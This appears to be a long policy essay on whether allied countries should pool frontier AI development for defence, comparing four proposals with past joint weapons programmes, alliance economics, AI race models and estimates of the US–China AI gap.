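The first founder receives the value of *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six values are enough to work out the whole equation, including *k*. In a suitable number system, someone with only five values learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits them equally well.

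The mathematics is sound, but it protects a stored model much better than a running one. To run the model at a practical speed, chips have to decrypt the weights first. So while the model is running, which for a military model would probably be all the time, its complete weights are in the memory of machines in a particular country. A government that seized those machines, or had secretly altered them beforehand, might be able to copy the weights.

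Belfield describes chip features that could make shared control harder to evade, although he suggests them for a separate agreement on chip exports. With "multiparty control", chips would begin a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. With "remote enforcement", each chip would need a regularly renewed certificate and would slow down or stop without one. Someone can defeat an off switch by blocking its signal, but these chips would stop if the approval didn't arrive. Manufacturers would have to build the features into new generations of chips, so a project that started soon would have to manage without them. A government that held the chips might also eventually find a way around the features.

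### Two plans without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have considerable AI talent and computing power but could not stay at the frontier alone. Researchers at Oxford led the work. The blueprint excludes the United States and China and does not list members. Most of the computing capacity it relies on is in the European Union.

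The blueprint projects these costs for the largest training run and the largest cluster in each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and the cost of a cluster by a factor of 1.9. Their projections leave out researchers' pay, and a leading company may carry out several such runs in a year. They acknowledge that others expect much higher costs. If the trend they project continued, a leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, less than a twentieth of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could probably afford $38 billion, but it is hard to see how they could afford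 $1 trillion without the United States.

They don't think the partnership needs to match American spending. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with less money, and suggest concentrating on reliable models that hospitals and governments could trust. This seems a reasonable commercial strategy, but it may not satisfy a defence ministry that fears an adversary with a better model.

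The blueprint also relied on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the EU only opened its call for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but this includes people born elsewhere who now work in the United States, many of whom may not want to move.

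The security case is stronger. Abecassis and colleagues argue that armed forces shouldn't depend on a model whose owner can withdraw it. They consider freely available models only a partial answer. The licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military uses, and security agencies will probably press companies not to release more dangerous models.

Events seven months later supported their argument. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. The US government later lifted the restrictions, but the allies had lost access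 even though they had done nothing comparable to Turkey's purchase of a Russian weapon.

A partnership of bridge powers would not remove this danger because, as its proponents accept, it would still need American chips. Winter-Levy treats pooling as one of several strategies. The right choice depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheaper alternatives. A country can manage with a cheaper model if the gap is small. If the gap is large and progress is fast, some countries may do better to control something that American AI companies can't do without, as the Netherlands already does through ASML. The Netherlands might gain more from that than from a share in a joint laboratory.

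The members of CFG's "CERN for AI" would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada also joining as founders. About €25 billion of its first three-year budget of €30–35 billion would pay for data centres. AI chips last only about four years, so members would face another large bill soon after that budget ran out.

Government representatives would sit on the board, and the weight of their votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the founders would negotiate the exact threshold for some of them. CFG also wants clear procedures for suspending a member's votes, restricting its access and, for serious breaches, expelling it. Turkey's ministers complained that the F-35 agreement had no provision for the way the United States removed Turkey from the programme, so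 written rules would be an improvement.

The institution would restrict access more tightly as its models became more capable. At first it would publish them openly. Later it would license the weights to approved companies, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, where users could only send them queries. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but members would have no copies of the models most useful to their armed forces.

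### Who could use the model for defence

| Plan | Military use | Members that could use the model for defence without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Open | The United States; an ally only within the terms of its licence |
| Forethought | Not excluded, but the project could ban dangerous uses | None under the main proposal; possibly the United States under the draft treaty |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Open in principle, since stronger armed forces are a stated benefit; no detailed rules | All members if they receive weights without military restrictions; otherwise perhaps none |
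| CFG | Left unstated, although cybersecurity is part of its work | Any member for openly published models; none for the most dangerous ones |

Only Belfield's plan clearly lets a member use the model for defence as it likes, and that member is the United States, which already has the world's leading AI companies. An ally with a licensed copy could run the model in its own country, but inspectors would limit how it adapted the model, and the United States would set the terms. F-35 partners are in a similar position.

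Forethought's main proposal would restrict the United States much more. The US could not deploy a new model, for its armed forces or anyone else, without the consent of five other founders. Washington seems unlikely to accept that for a military system. The Pentagon had hoped to use Intelsat's shared network for everything except classified messages, but armed forces set up their own satellites.

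The draft treaty might let the United States do the same with AI. Approval for members' own large training runs is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States has. The United States could therefore approve a large military model of its own, subject to the project's oversight, and refuse permission to Britain or Germany. To get equal treatment, the smaller founders would have to add these approvals to the list and restore the consent rule.

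The Oxford blueprint could give members the most freedom. It assumes for illustration that the project would license its models, but it lets the founders choose between licences, central access, open release or a mixture. If each member received the weights with no limits on military use, it would have more operational sovereignty than any F-35 partner. The founders would need to agree on access and any limits on use before sharing the first model, because they could not take the weights back if some members later objected to what another did with them, as Germany objected to selling Typhoons to Saudi Arabia.

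European planners have tended to set military AI aside. *CERN for AI* covers security at length but sets no rule for armed forces. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, lists military AI among the important questions outside its scope. Limiting such a large subject is reasonable, but it leaves governments without a detailed European proposal for the hardest part of an allied project.

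### What governments had adopted by December 2026

No government appears to have adopted any of the four plans. The closest project is EFAI, a new European research laboratory. Telecompaper reports that it will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

That purpose is close to those of the Oxford blueprint and *CERN for AI*, but EFAI is much smaller. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion is about a thirtieth of what CFG recommends. By the blueprint's estimates, that sum would pay for roughly one leading training run at 2026 prices, and less than half of one in 2027. EFAI can also draw on public computing capacity, so it may be able to do more than these estimates suggest. Britain, Canada and Switzerland were not among the founding states.

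The United States has preferred looser arrangements. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported in June that the country was expanding Pax Silica, a group of partner countries concerned with AI and its supply chains. G7 leaders have also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Neither is a joint project to train a frontier model.

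Other agreements in late 2026 were mostly about safety or access for researchers. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November several governments reaffirmed their shared interest in safe and widely available AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Under an EU scheme called RAISE, companies and foundations offer scientists models, data and computing time (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

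Forethought did not expect quick adoption, but wanted a detailed plan ready in case some event suddenly changed political opinion. The American cut-off in June may have been such an event for some allies, and six months later seven European states had a joint laboratory on paper. There is no direct evidence that the cut-off led to the laboratory. The seven states have not said that they would let it replace any of their own military AI programmes.

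## Whether a joint programme ends national ones

The inner claim is that members stop or shrink their own military programmes once they have a joint one. The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who decides | Members' operational sovereignty | National programmes that ended | National programmes that continued or began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | Four governments, by consensus | Free to fly and repair; shared upgrades need all four | None | France's Rafale, after France left |
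| FCAS | Three governments; two companies disputed the lead | Never settled | None | A German-backed fighter, from 2026 |
| GCAP | Three governments, with one joint design company | Too early to judge | Japan's F-X and Britain's Tempest, both part of GCAP since 2022 | None so far |
| F-35 | The United States | Free to fly; the United States controls source code and upgrades | None clearly | Turkey's Kaan |
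| AUKUS Pillar II | Each government, for its own forces | High, except for passing on American technology | None | Australia's Ghost Shark; British military AI |
| DIANA | A board of all 32 allies; each buys alone | Each ally controls what it buys | None | National purchasing everywhere |
| NATO's Maven | NATO runs it; Palantir develops it | NATO can run it alone but needs Palantir's updates | None known | France's Arcadia |
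| Wartime atomic project | The United States, in practice | Almost none | Britain's bomb project, from 1943 | Britain's bomb project again, from 1947 |
| Multilateral Force and Nuclear Planning Group | The United States | None over American warheads | None; West Germany had already renounced the bomb | British and French nuclear forces; Italy's missile until 1975 |

Governments clearly gave up a national programme for a joint one in only two of the nine cases, and most of the other governments had little to give up. Britain set aside its bomb project in 1943 and returned to it after the war. Japan and Britain merged their planned fighters into GCAP, but that aircraft is still in design and either government could change its mind.

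The sample is also lopsided. Britain appears in eight of the nine rows, and a government determined to have its own weapon may never join a joint programme.

### Cost, trust and decisiveness

Cost best explains who joined. In 1943 Britain could not spare the workers and steel for a bomb. The Eurofighter partners had no realistic way to build a fighter alone after France left, and most F-35 partners could never have developed a stealth aircraft alone. Governments kept national versions that were cheap. No AUKUS member gave up its own undersea drones, and France could afford its own alternative to Maven.

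A high price seems to keep a government in a joint programme only if that government can accept sharing the weapon. Some governments have paid for their own weapons even when they could barely afford them. Britain began its post-war bomb when it was close to bankruptcy, and France paid the whole cost of the Rafale. Germany is backing a new fighter after FCAS, although fighters have become no cheaper.

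If cost is the main explanation, the cases are only weak evidence for the inner claim. Cost might lead most allies to leave frontier AI training to a joint project, but not the cheaper work of adapting finished models.

Trust in the lead nation explains some of the remaining cases. West Germany relied on American protection and never built a bomb. Turkey continued with the Kaan after its expulsion from the F-35 programme, and Canada took a seat at GCAP during tensions with Washington. But this explanation does not apply to Eurofighter and GCAP, which have no lead nation. Britain also kept its own warheads after 1958, even though the United States was again sharing nuclear technology with it. Most F-35 users kept their aircraft in 2025 and 2026, although their politicians openly doubted American reliability.

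An ally may also keep a national programme for bargaining power, as Britain's nuclear tests suggested. Lowy Institute's *Drones give Australia a stronger hand in AUKUS* makes a similar argument, that Australia can gain influence within AUKUS without an industrial base like America's, as long as it is very good at the technologies its geography demands. By October 2026 the Melbourne company C2 Robotics had delivered its first Speartooth undersea vehicles to the US Navy, and it has also sold maritime drones to Germany. Australia's influence is still limited by its dependence on the United States for submarines. But a government that values its national programme for bargaining power won't close it just because the joint one is going well.

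Britain joined the Manhattan Project on poor terms because it hoped for a bomb that could win the war. After the war, Congress was unwilling to share such a powerful weapon, and Britain and France were unwilling to go without one. West Germany and Canada did go without, but both could count on American protection. Less decisive technology, such as the vehicle-recognition models that the AUKUS partners exchanged, was easier to share, but sharing it did not end national programmes either.

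Cost therefore looks like the strongest of the three explanations. Trust seems to affect how much members hedge, and belief in a decisive weapon brings allies together mainly in wartime.

### Who pays when an ally already provides the defence

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) offers a general theory of when allies cut back their own efforts. It treats shared defence as a collective good, which means that nobody can easily stop a member that hasn't paid from benefiting, that supplying one more member costs little or nothing, or both. Forces that deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe protected Denmark whatever Denmark spent.

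Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that an alliance will spend less on defence than would be best for its members as a group, and that the larger members will pay more than their share.

NATO's figures for 1964 mostly fit the pattern of larger economies spending a larger share of national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The United States accounted for about 60% of the members' combined national product and about 71% of their defence spending. Portugal is the large exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest rate of spending, 7.7%. Across all 14 countries in the data, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence is 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73.

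Olson and Zeckhauser illustrated the logic with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose each unit of defence costs 4. Big Atlantis values the *n*th unit at 12 − *n*. Little Atlantis is half the size and values it at half as much, 6 − *n*/2.

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis buys 8 units, because the eighth is worth 4 to it and a ninth would be worth only 3. Little Atlantis buys 4. As allies, each benefits from everything the other buys. With 8 units already available, a ninth is worth only 1.5 to Little Atlantis, so it buys nothing and gets a third of the total benefit without paying. A ninth unit would be worth 4.5 to the two countries together, more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone.

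As the inner claim predicts, Little Atlantis closed its national programme of 4 units because its ally provided enough. American officials often condemn this as free-riding, but supporters of a joint AI project hope for much the same outcome. However, a member with no reason to keep its own programme also has no reason to pay for the joint one.

From the 1970s, the economist Todd Sandler and others corrected the theory by pointing out that military spending usually yields "joint products", meaning several benefits at once, some of which go only to the country that pays. Portugal's spending on its colonial wars in Africa, for example, did nothing to protect Denmark.

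Suppose the first two units Little Atlantis buys would also patrol its fishing grounds, which is worth an extra 3 per unit to Little Atlantis and nothing to Big Atlantis. Little Atlantis now buys those two units, and Big Atlantis cuts back to 6 units.

| | Big Atlantis buys | Little Atlantis buys | Little Atlantis's share of the combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| Alliance, all benefits shared | 8 | 0 | 0% |
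| Alliance, with fishing patrols | 6 | 2 | 25% |

The joint-product version fits an AI model that members can also use privately. If the model helps to deter an attack, every ally is safer, including those that paid nothing. But only governments with access can use it in their hospitals, tax offices and intelligence services, and the project can refuse access to a government that doesn't pay. Smaller members would have a good reason to contribute, as Canada had for joining the NATO Innovation Fund, which made its companies eligible for investment. That reason would mostly disappear if the project published the model's weights, as CFG suggests for early models.

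Members that pay for a joint programme may still keep their own programmes. Little Atlantis keeps two units because its ally won't patrol its fishing grounds. An AI project's members would likewise keep paying at home for whatever the joint model did not give them, such as contracts for their companies or the freedom to act without asking.

Olson and Zeckhauser also described a special case in which, during an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity, a country may not reduce its own effort at all when its allies increase theirs. Britain moved its bomb scientists into the American project, but its overall war effort did not fall between 1941 and 1944, even as American strength grew. If governments came to see AI as a matter of survival, they might likewise respond to a successful joint project by shifting money to other military AI instead of saving it.

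### How an AI model differs from an aircraft

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so no member would need a second programme just to have enough copies. This supports the claim that a joint programme would end its members' national ones. But an AI project would have less factory work to share out, so jobs would do less to keep governments committed than they did for Eurofighter.

The same model can serve civil and military users, which on balance probably makes a joint programme less likely to replace national ones. Sharing a model spreads the cost of training over more users. But a government that gives up its national model gives up control over technology in its banks and hospitals as well as its armed forces, which is much more than an air force gives up when it shares a fighter.

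A dispute over one use can also interrupt all the others. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) traces Anthropic's quarrel with the US government to the company's refusal to allow two military uses, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order of June 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round a Fable 5 safeguard meant to stop people using the model to find weaknesses in software. When the company switched the model off, customers who used it for ordinary work lost it too.

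Models also need constant updates. City AM's *UK defence chief* reported that Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's most senior officer, said the armed forces would lose future wars unless they could exploit new models "every six months or quicker". At that pace, the AUKUS partners would have missed three generations of models while they prepared their submarine-detection algorithms for a first flight. Frequent updates would support the inner claim if the joint project kept up, because a member that left would soon fall behind. If the project was slow, members would want faster national programmes, and the record of joint programmes suggests that this is the greater risk.

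Unlike a delivered F-35, a hosted model can become unavailable at once, which clearly weakens the inner claim. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. A US order had barred foreign nationals from using the models, both inside the United States and abroad. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company could not easily apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service, so it turned both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first American export control on specific AI models rather than on hardware such as chips.

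The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order made no exception for close allies Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The 200 institutions that Anthropic had allowed to test for vulnerabilities had to stop immediately. Emmanuel Macron called the ban a "wake-up call".

Without the joint model's weights, a member would have to rely on access that another government could cut off. A member that held the weights would not have this problem, and it could adapt the model alone. It would also have much less reason to train its own frontier model, because it would already have most of what a national model could offer. But sharing the weights would encourage national programmes in the rest of military AI. Each member would probably set up its own team to adapt its copy, and a better joint model would give those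 teams more to work with.

### Britain's argument over American AI

Britain already depends on that kind of access. It is one of the United States' closest military partners, and in 2026 its politicians argued about how much it should rely on American AI.

The argument began with public services. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) reports that on 3 June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir the most concerning example of the public sector's reliance on a few large suppliers. The MPs urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's health service contract and to explain what it meant by technological sovereignty.

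The order to Anthropic came nine days later. In July the committee argued that the order showed how a foreign power could cut off access to key technologies, and Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) applied the warning to researchers. According to *Locked in*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, Washington had also asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them. If that continued, Britain would find it harder to check the safety of models that its public services and armed forces might use.

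The government published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan after the committee's warning. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of this is for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. That is about $1 billion, less than a fifth of the Oxford blueprint's estimate for the largest AI cluster of 2026. The plan could give Britain a fallback, but it is too small to match the leading American companies.

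Defence has more money. The four-year Defence Investment Plan includes over £5 billion for military AI systems and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network to link sensors with weapons, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Some of this money may well go to American suppliers, so not all of it is evidence of independence.

The Ministry of Defence has tied itself more closely to one of them, Palantir. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) found in *Revealed* that the ministry gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition while the company was leading a private review of how the ministry buys software. Palantir recommended less paperwork and more extensions of existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the company's 35 recommendations outright.

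Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, expect Britain to keep relying on American technology, and describe anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" and an untrustworthy ally. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Britain's agreement with Ukraine offers a partial alternative, because it lets Britain train its own military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. The data makes those systems more useful, but the agreement does not provide a frontier model to build them on.

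The counterargument is that dependence is acceptable if it brings better systems. IPPR describes a camp that thinks Britain can't compete and should negotiate the best access it can get. Knighton's warning supports that camp. If keeping up with the frontier decides wars, and the frontier is American, a force that waits for a British model may fight using a worse one. Tristan Shortland of the technology company Infinity Group told SC Media UK that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Washington also later lifted the June restrictions.

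The reply is strong if only average performance matters. If an American system did a job twice as well as a British one, Britain would do better on average by relying on it unless it expected to lose access more than half the time. But Britain would be most likely to lose access when the two governments disagreed, perhaps during a crisis in which British forces needed the system badly, so the average is a poor guide. A commander might reasonably prefer a weaker model that was certain to work during such a crisis.

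Britain could use American models day to day and keep a weaker one at home as a reserve. This would limit the damage from a cut-off, but British forces would still lose the better system. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that organisations can gain considerable control through domestic hosting, freely available models and systems that can switch between suppliers, but that they remain strategically dependent if foreign companies control the most capable models.

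IPPR would prefer Britain to manage its dependence on American models together with other middle powers. It doubts that Britain could control an essential part of the AI supply chain alone, but thinks a group of countries that pooled substantial capabilities could become indispensable. This resembles the argument for an allied AI project without the United States, but IPPR's aim is to get better terms for using American models. Britain could join such a group and still want its own reserve model and the engineers to adapt it for its armed forces.

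## How a rival bloc responds to a joint programme

Without a joint AI project, an alliance's members would still build AI separately. American companies would keep training frontier models, and governments such as Britain's and France's would keep funding their own military AI. China, the most likely rival, already has those efforts to worry about. The outer claim therefore depends on how much pooling would add to China's existing fears.

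Belfield mostly compares an allied project with one the United States runs alone, and almost any project looks reassuring beside that. He also ranks an allied project above private companies on avoiding rivalry and conflict, which is the more useful comparison.

### The case for calm

Belfield argues that the allies together make nearly all of the most advanced chips and have a clear lead in talent, so their joint project would be well ahead of any other and could spend longer on testing and security than a company with competitors close behind.

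Belfield also argues that having so many partners would make a surprise attack harder to hide. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which data it will use. He suggests sharing some of this with the rival, along with edited risk assessments, to reassure it without helping it compete.

The point about surprise is weaker when the alternative is a group of companies. Companies command no armed forces, so Beijing might find several of them less threatening than one project that openly serves the defence of nine countries. But Chinese planners have probably never thought of American AI companies as independent of the US government, and the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models probably did not change that view.

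### The case for alarm

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare a single Western project with several. They accept that a bigger lead would reduce the pressure to race, but doubt that merging the projects would produce one.

China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the West down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would be a more valuable target for spies, who might attack earlier, before its security was in place. The project could also lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas than competing companies would.

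Politics could also keep the West from using any lead it gained. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if governments had merged their projects to beat China, they might find it harder to justify a pause when it mattered most.

They expect smaller gains at home than Belfield does. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and governments could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research.

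Davidson and Hadshar stress that nobody can yet tell whether centralising would be good or bad. They guess that it would probably intensify racing between the United States and China, but say they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to speed up or if the American merger went surprisingly well. They also guess that centralising would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. An allied project in which several governments had real votes might concentrate power less, though it would probably be slower.

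### Counting the usable lead

The disagreement comes down to a simple sum. The usable lead is the time that the bloc has to itself with a given level of AI:

usable lead = rival's arrival time − bloc's arrival time − time lost to theft

The rival's arrival time here is how long it would take without stealing anything. Suppose with separate projects the leading American company would arrive in 24 months and China in 31. That seven-month gap is about what Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes between the two countries' models. Suppose also that theft saves China two months. The rest of the table is invented to illustrate the calculation.

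| Case | Rival arrives (month) | Bloc arrives (month) | Months lost to theft | Usable lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | 31 | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling saves the bloc four months; China does not react | 31 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| As above, but China merges its projects and saves four months | 27 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| As above, and China steals more | 27 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Pooling delays the bloc by four months; China does not react | 31 | 28 | 2 | 1 |

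Pooling lengthens the usable lead only if it saves the bloc more months than the rival gains from speeding up and stealing more. If a chip shortage limited China's saving to one month, the bloc would keep an eight-month lead and Belfield would be right. If four partners suffered the full delay that the cube-root rule predicts, they would need 38 months, and China would arrive seven months earlier. Pooled computing power would offset some of that delay, but nobody knows how much.

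A rival that stole the finished weights would catch up at once, so the most it could gain from theft is the length of the lead. In this example, China could gain up to seven months if the projects stay separate and eleven if they merge successfully. A longer lead therefore gives the rival more reason to steal, even if nothing else about the project alarms it.

The sum leaves out how the bloc would use its lead. If political pressure let the project spend only a third of a nine-month lead on safety, it would have three months of extra testing, less than a company that used all of a five-month lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on Gwern.net, asks supporters of a race what they would do with a year's supremacy. They could try to cripple China's programme by hacking or bombing it, share the technology, or enjoy fast economic growth until China caught up. The essay argues that a government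 is unlikely to carry out any plan that would secure its position for good, and that winning would show other countries what is possible and set them racing too. Supporters of an allied project can reply that a few months of careful testing are worth having even if the lead then disappears, but they would need to commit the project to that testing in advance.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses game theory to analyse the pressure to neglect safety in a race to build AI. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability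 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards another team's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous if it did, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

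*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. In this version, halving the number of teams helps exactly as much as halving the enmity between them.

The paper also gives formulas for races in which each team knows only its own capability, and for races in which all teams know each other's. The three versions give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.

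| | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two blocs, enmity unchanged | 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two blocs, enmity higher | 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Two blocs, enmity at its maximum | 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Merging five separate projects into two blocs would greatly reduce the risk if enmity stayed the same. If the merger raised enmity to the maximum, most or all of that benefit would disappear, and in the last column the risk would be higher than with five projects.

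When every team's capability is public, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formula is consistent with Belfield's argument, because a longer lead permits more care, but greater enmity reduces that care. If pooling doubled both the lead and the enmity, the winner would be no more careful than before.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams dislike each other equally, though they acknowledge that a fuller model could vary this. American, British and French projects compete with each other, but each would much rather see one of the others succeed than see China succeed. Merging them would end only these milder rivalries, not the one with China. The model's estimate of how much a merger of allies would help is therefore probably too high.

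The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and negotiation. In it, a merged team is no more capable than any of its parts would have been, although the purpose of most proposals is to pool computing power. Enmity is also fixed, whereas the debate about AI blocs is largely about whether forming one would increase it.

The paper's most surprising result is that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This is weaker evidence against Belfield's plan to share information with the rival than it appears, because real projects know a good deal about their own progress. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns of the table, where openness either lowers the risk or makes no difference. The effect of openness also depends on how much skill matters. With two blocs, an enmity of 0.6 and μ at 2 instead of 1, openness raises the risk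 from 21% to 27%. The model gives no general reason to share or to hide capabilities, and it does not cover the sharing of safety plans, which might reassure a rival more.

### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead over China in AI is short by most measures, but estimates vary a lot. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI tested five areas, including cyber, mathematics and software engineering, and called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then.

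Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. On cyber tasks alone, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

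*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the smallest gap in months. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model had a score that an American model had reached 64 days earlier. The gap then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days on 3 December. Measuring on a single date can therefore make the lead look longer or shorter than it usually is.

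The lead may be longer than these public scores imply. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Military skills may also lag further behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American test in July 2026 gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 32.2% on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A week before, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the same model's arrival might have ended a lead that Americans put at six to twelve months. Both reports can be right, because a model can write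 and reason well without being good at breaking into networks.

The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), puts the difference in performance at around 3%. That figure can't be converted into time, because three points on a test may take a week or a year to gain. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and the copying of its models.

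A lead of between three and ten months leaves an allied project little room for its own delays.

### China's response to AUKUS and the F-35

China condemned AUKUS as soon as its members announced it in September 2021. The foreign ministry said that the partnership damaged regional peace, intensified an arms race and weakened efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 2022 China and Russia issued a joint statement that singled out the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Chinese diplomats also took the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency, where they argued that Australia should not receive submarine reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium. They withdrew a resolution criticising AUKUS in September 2022 after failing to win enough support.

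Most of China's criticism of AUKUS was about the submarines of Pillar I. China paid less attention to the joint technology work of Pillar II until April 2024, when the partners said they were considering working with Japan. China's foreign ministry then said it was gravely concerned, objected to exclusive groupings and told Japan to learn from history. Soviet leaders had likewise objected more to West Germany's part in NATO's planned nuclear fleet than to the fleet itself.

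China's clearest response to AUKUS so far has been diplomatic, and it is hard to show that AUKUS changed what China built. China has added nuclear submarines since AUKUS began in 2021, but it had already enlarged Huludao, its main yard for building them. In 2017 it had published its national plan to lead the world in AI. Its leaders have many other reasons to arm, including Taiwan and the US Navy, and AUKUS is not due to deliver any submarine to Australia until the early 2030s.

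A joint programme can also provoke a rival by accident. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, Gerald Mako warns that an autonomous undersea vehicle could misread a signal and escalate an encounter before anyone could intervene. An attack might then be indistinguishable from a software error. Pooling adds to this risk because the three partners certify autonomous systems differently and share their data unevenly, so their vehicles may behave differently in the same situation. Mako wants the partners to agree on emergency communication channels and rules for such incidents while still designing the first payloads.

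The F-35 programme became a target for theft. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft. Former American officials said the attack seemed to come from China, but the Chinese government denied involvement. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal military data, including files on the F-35.

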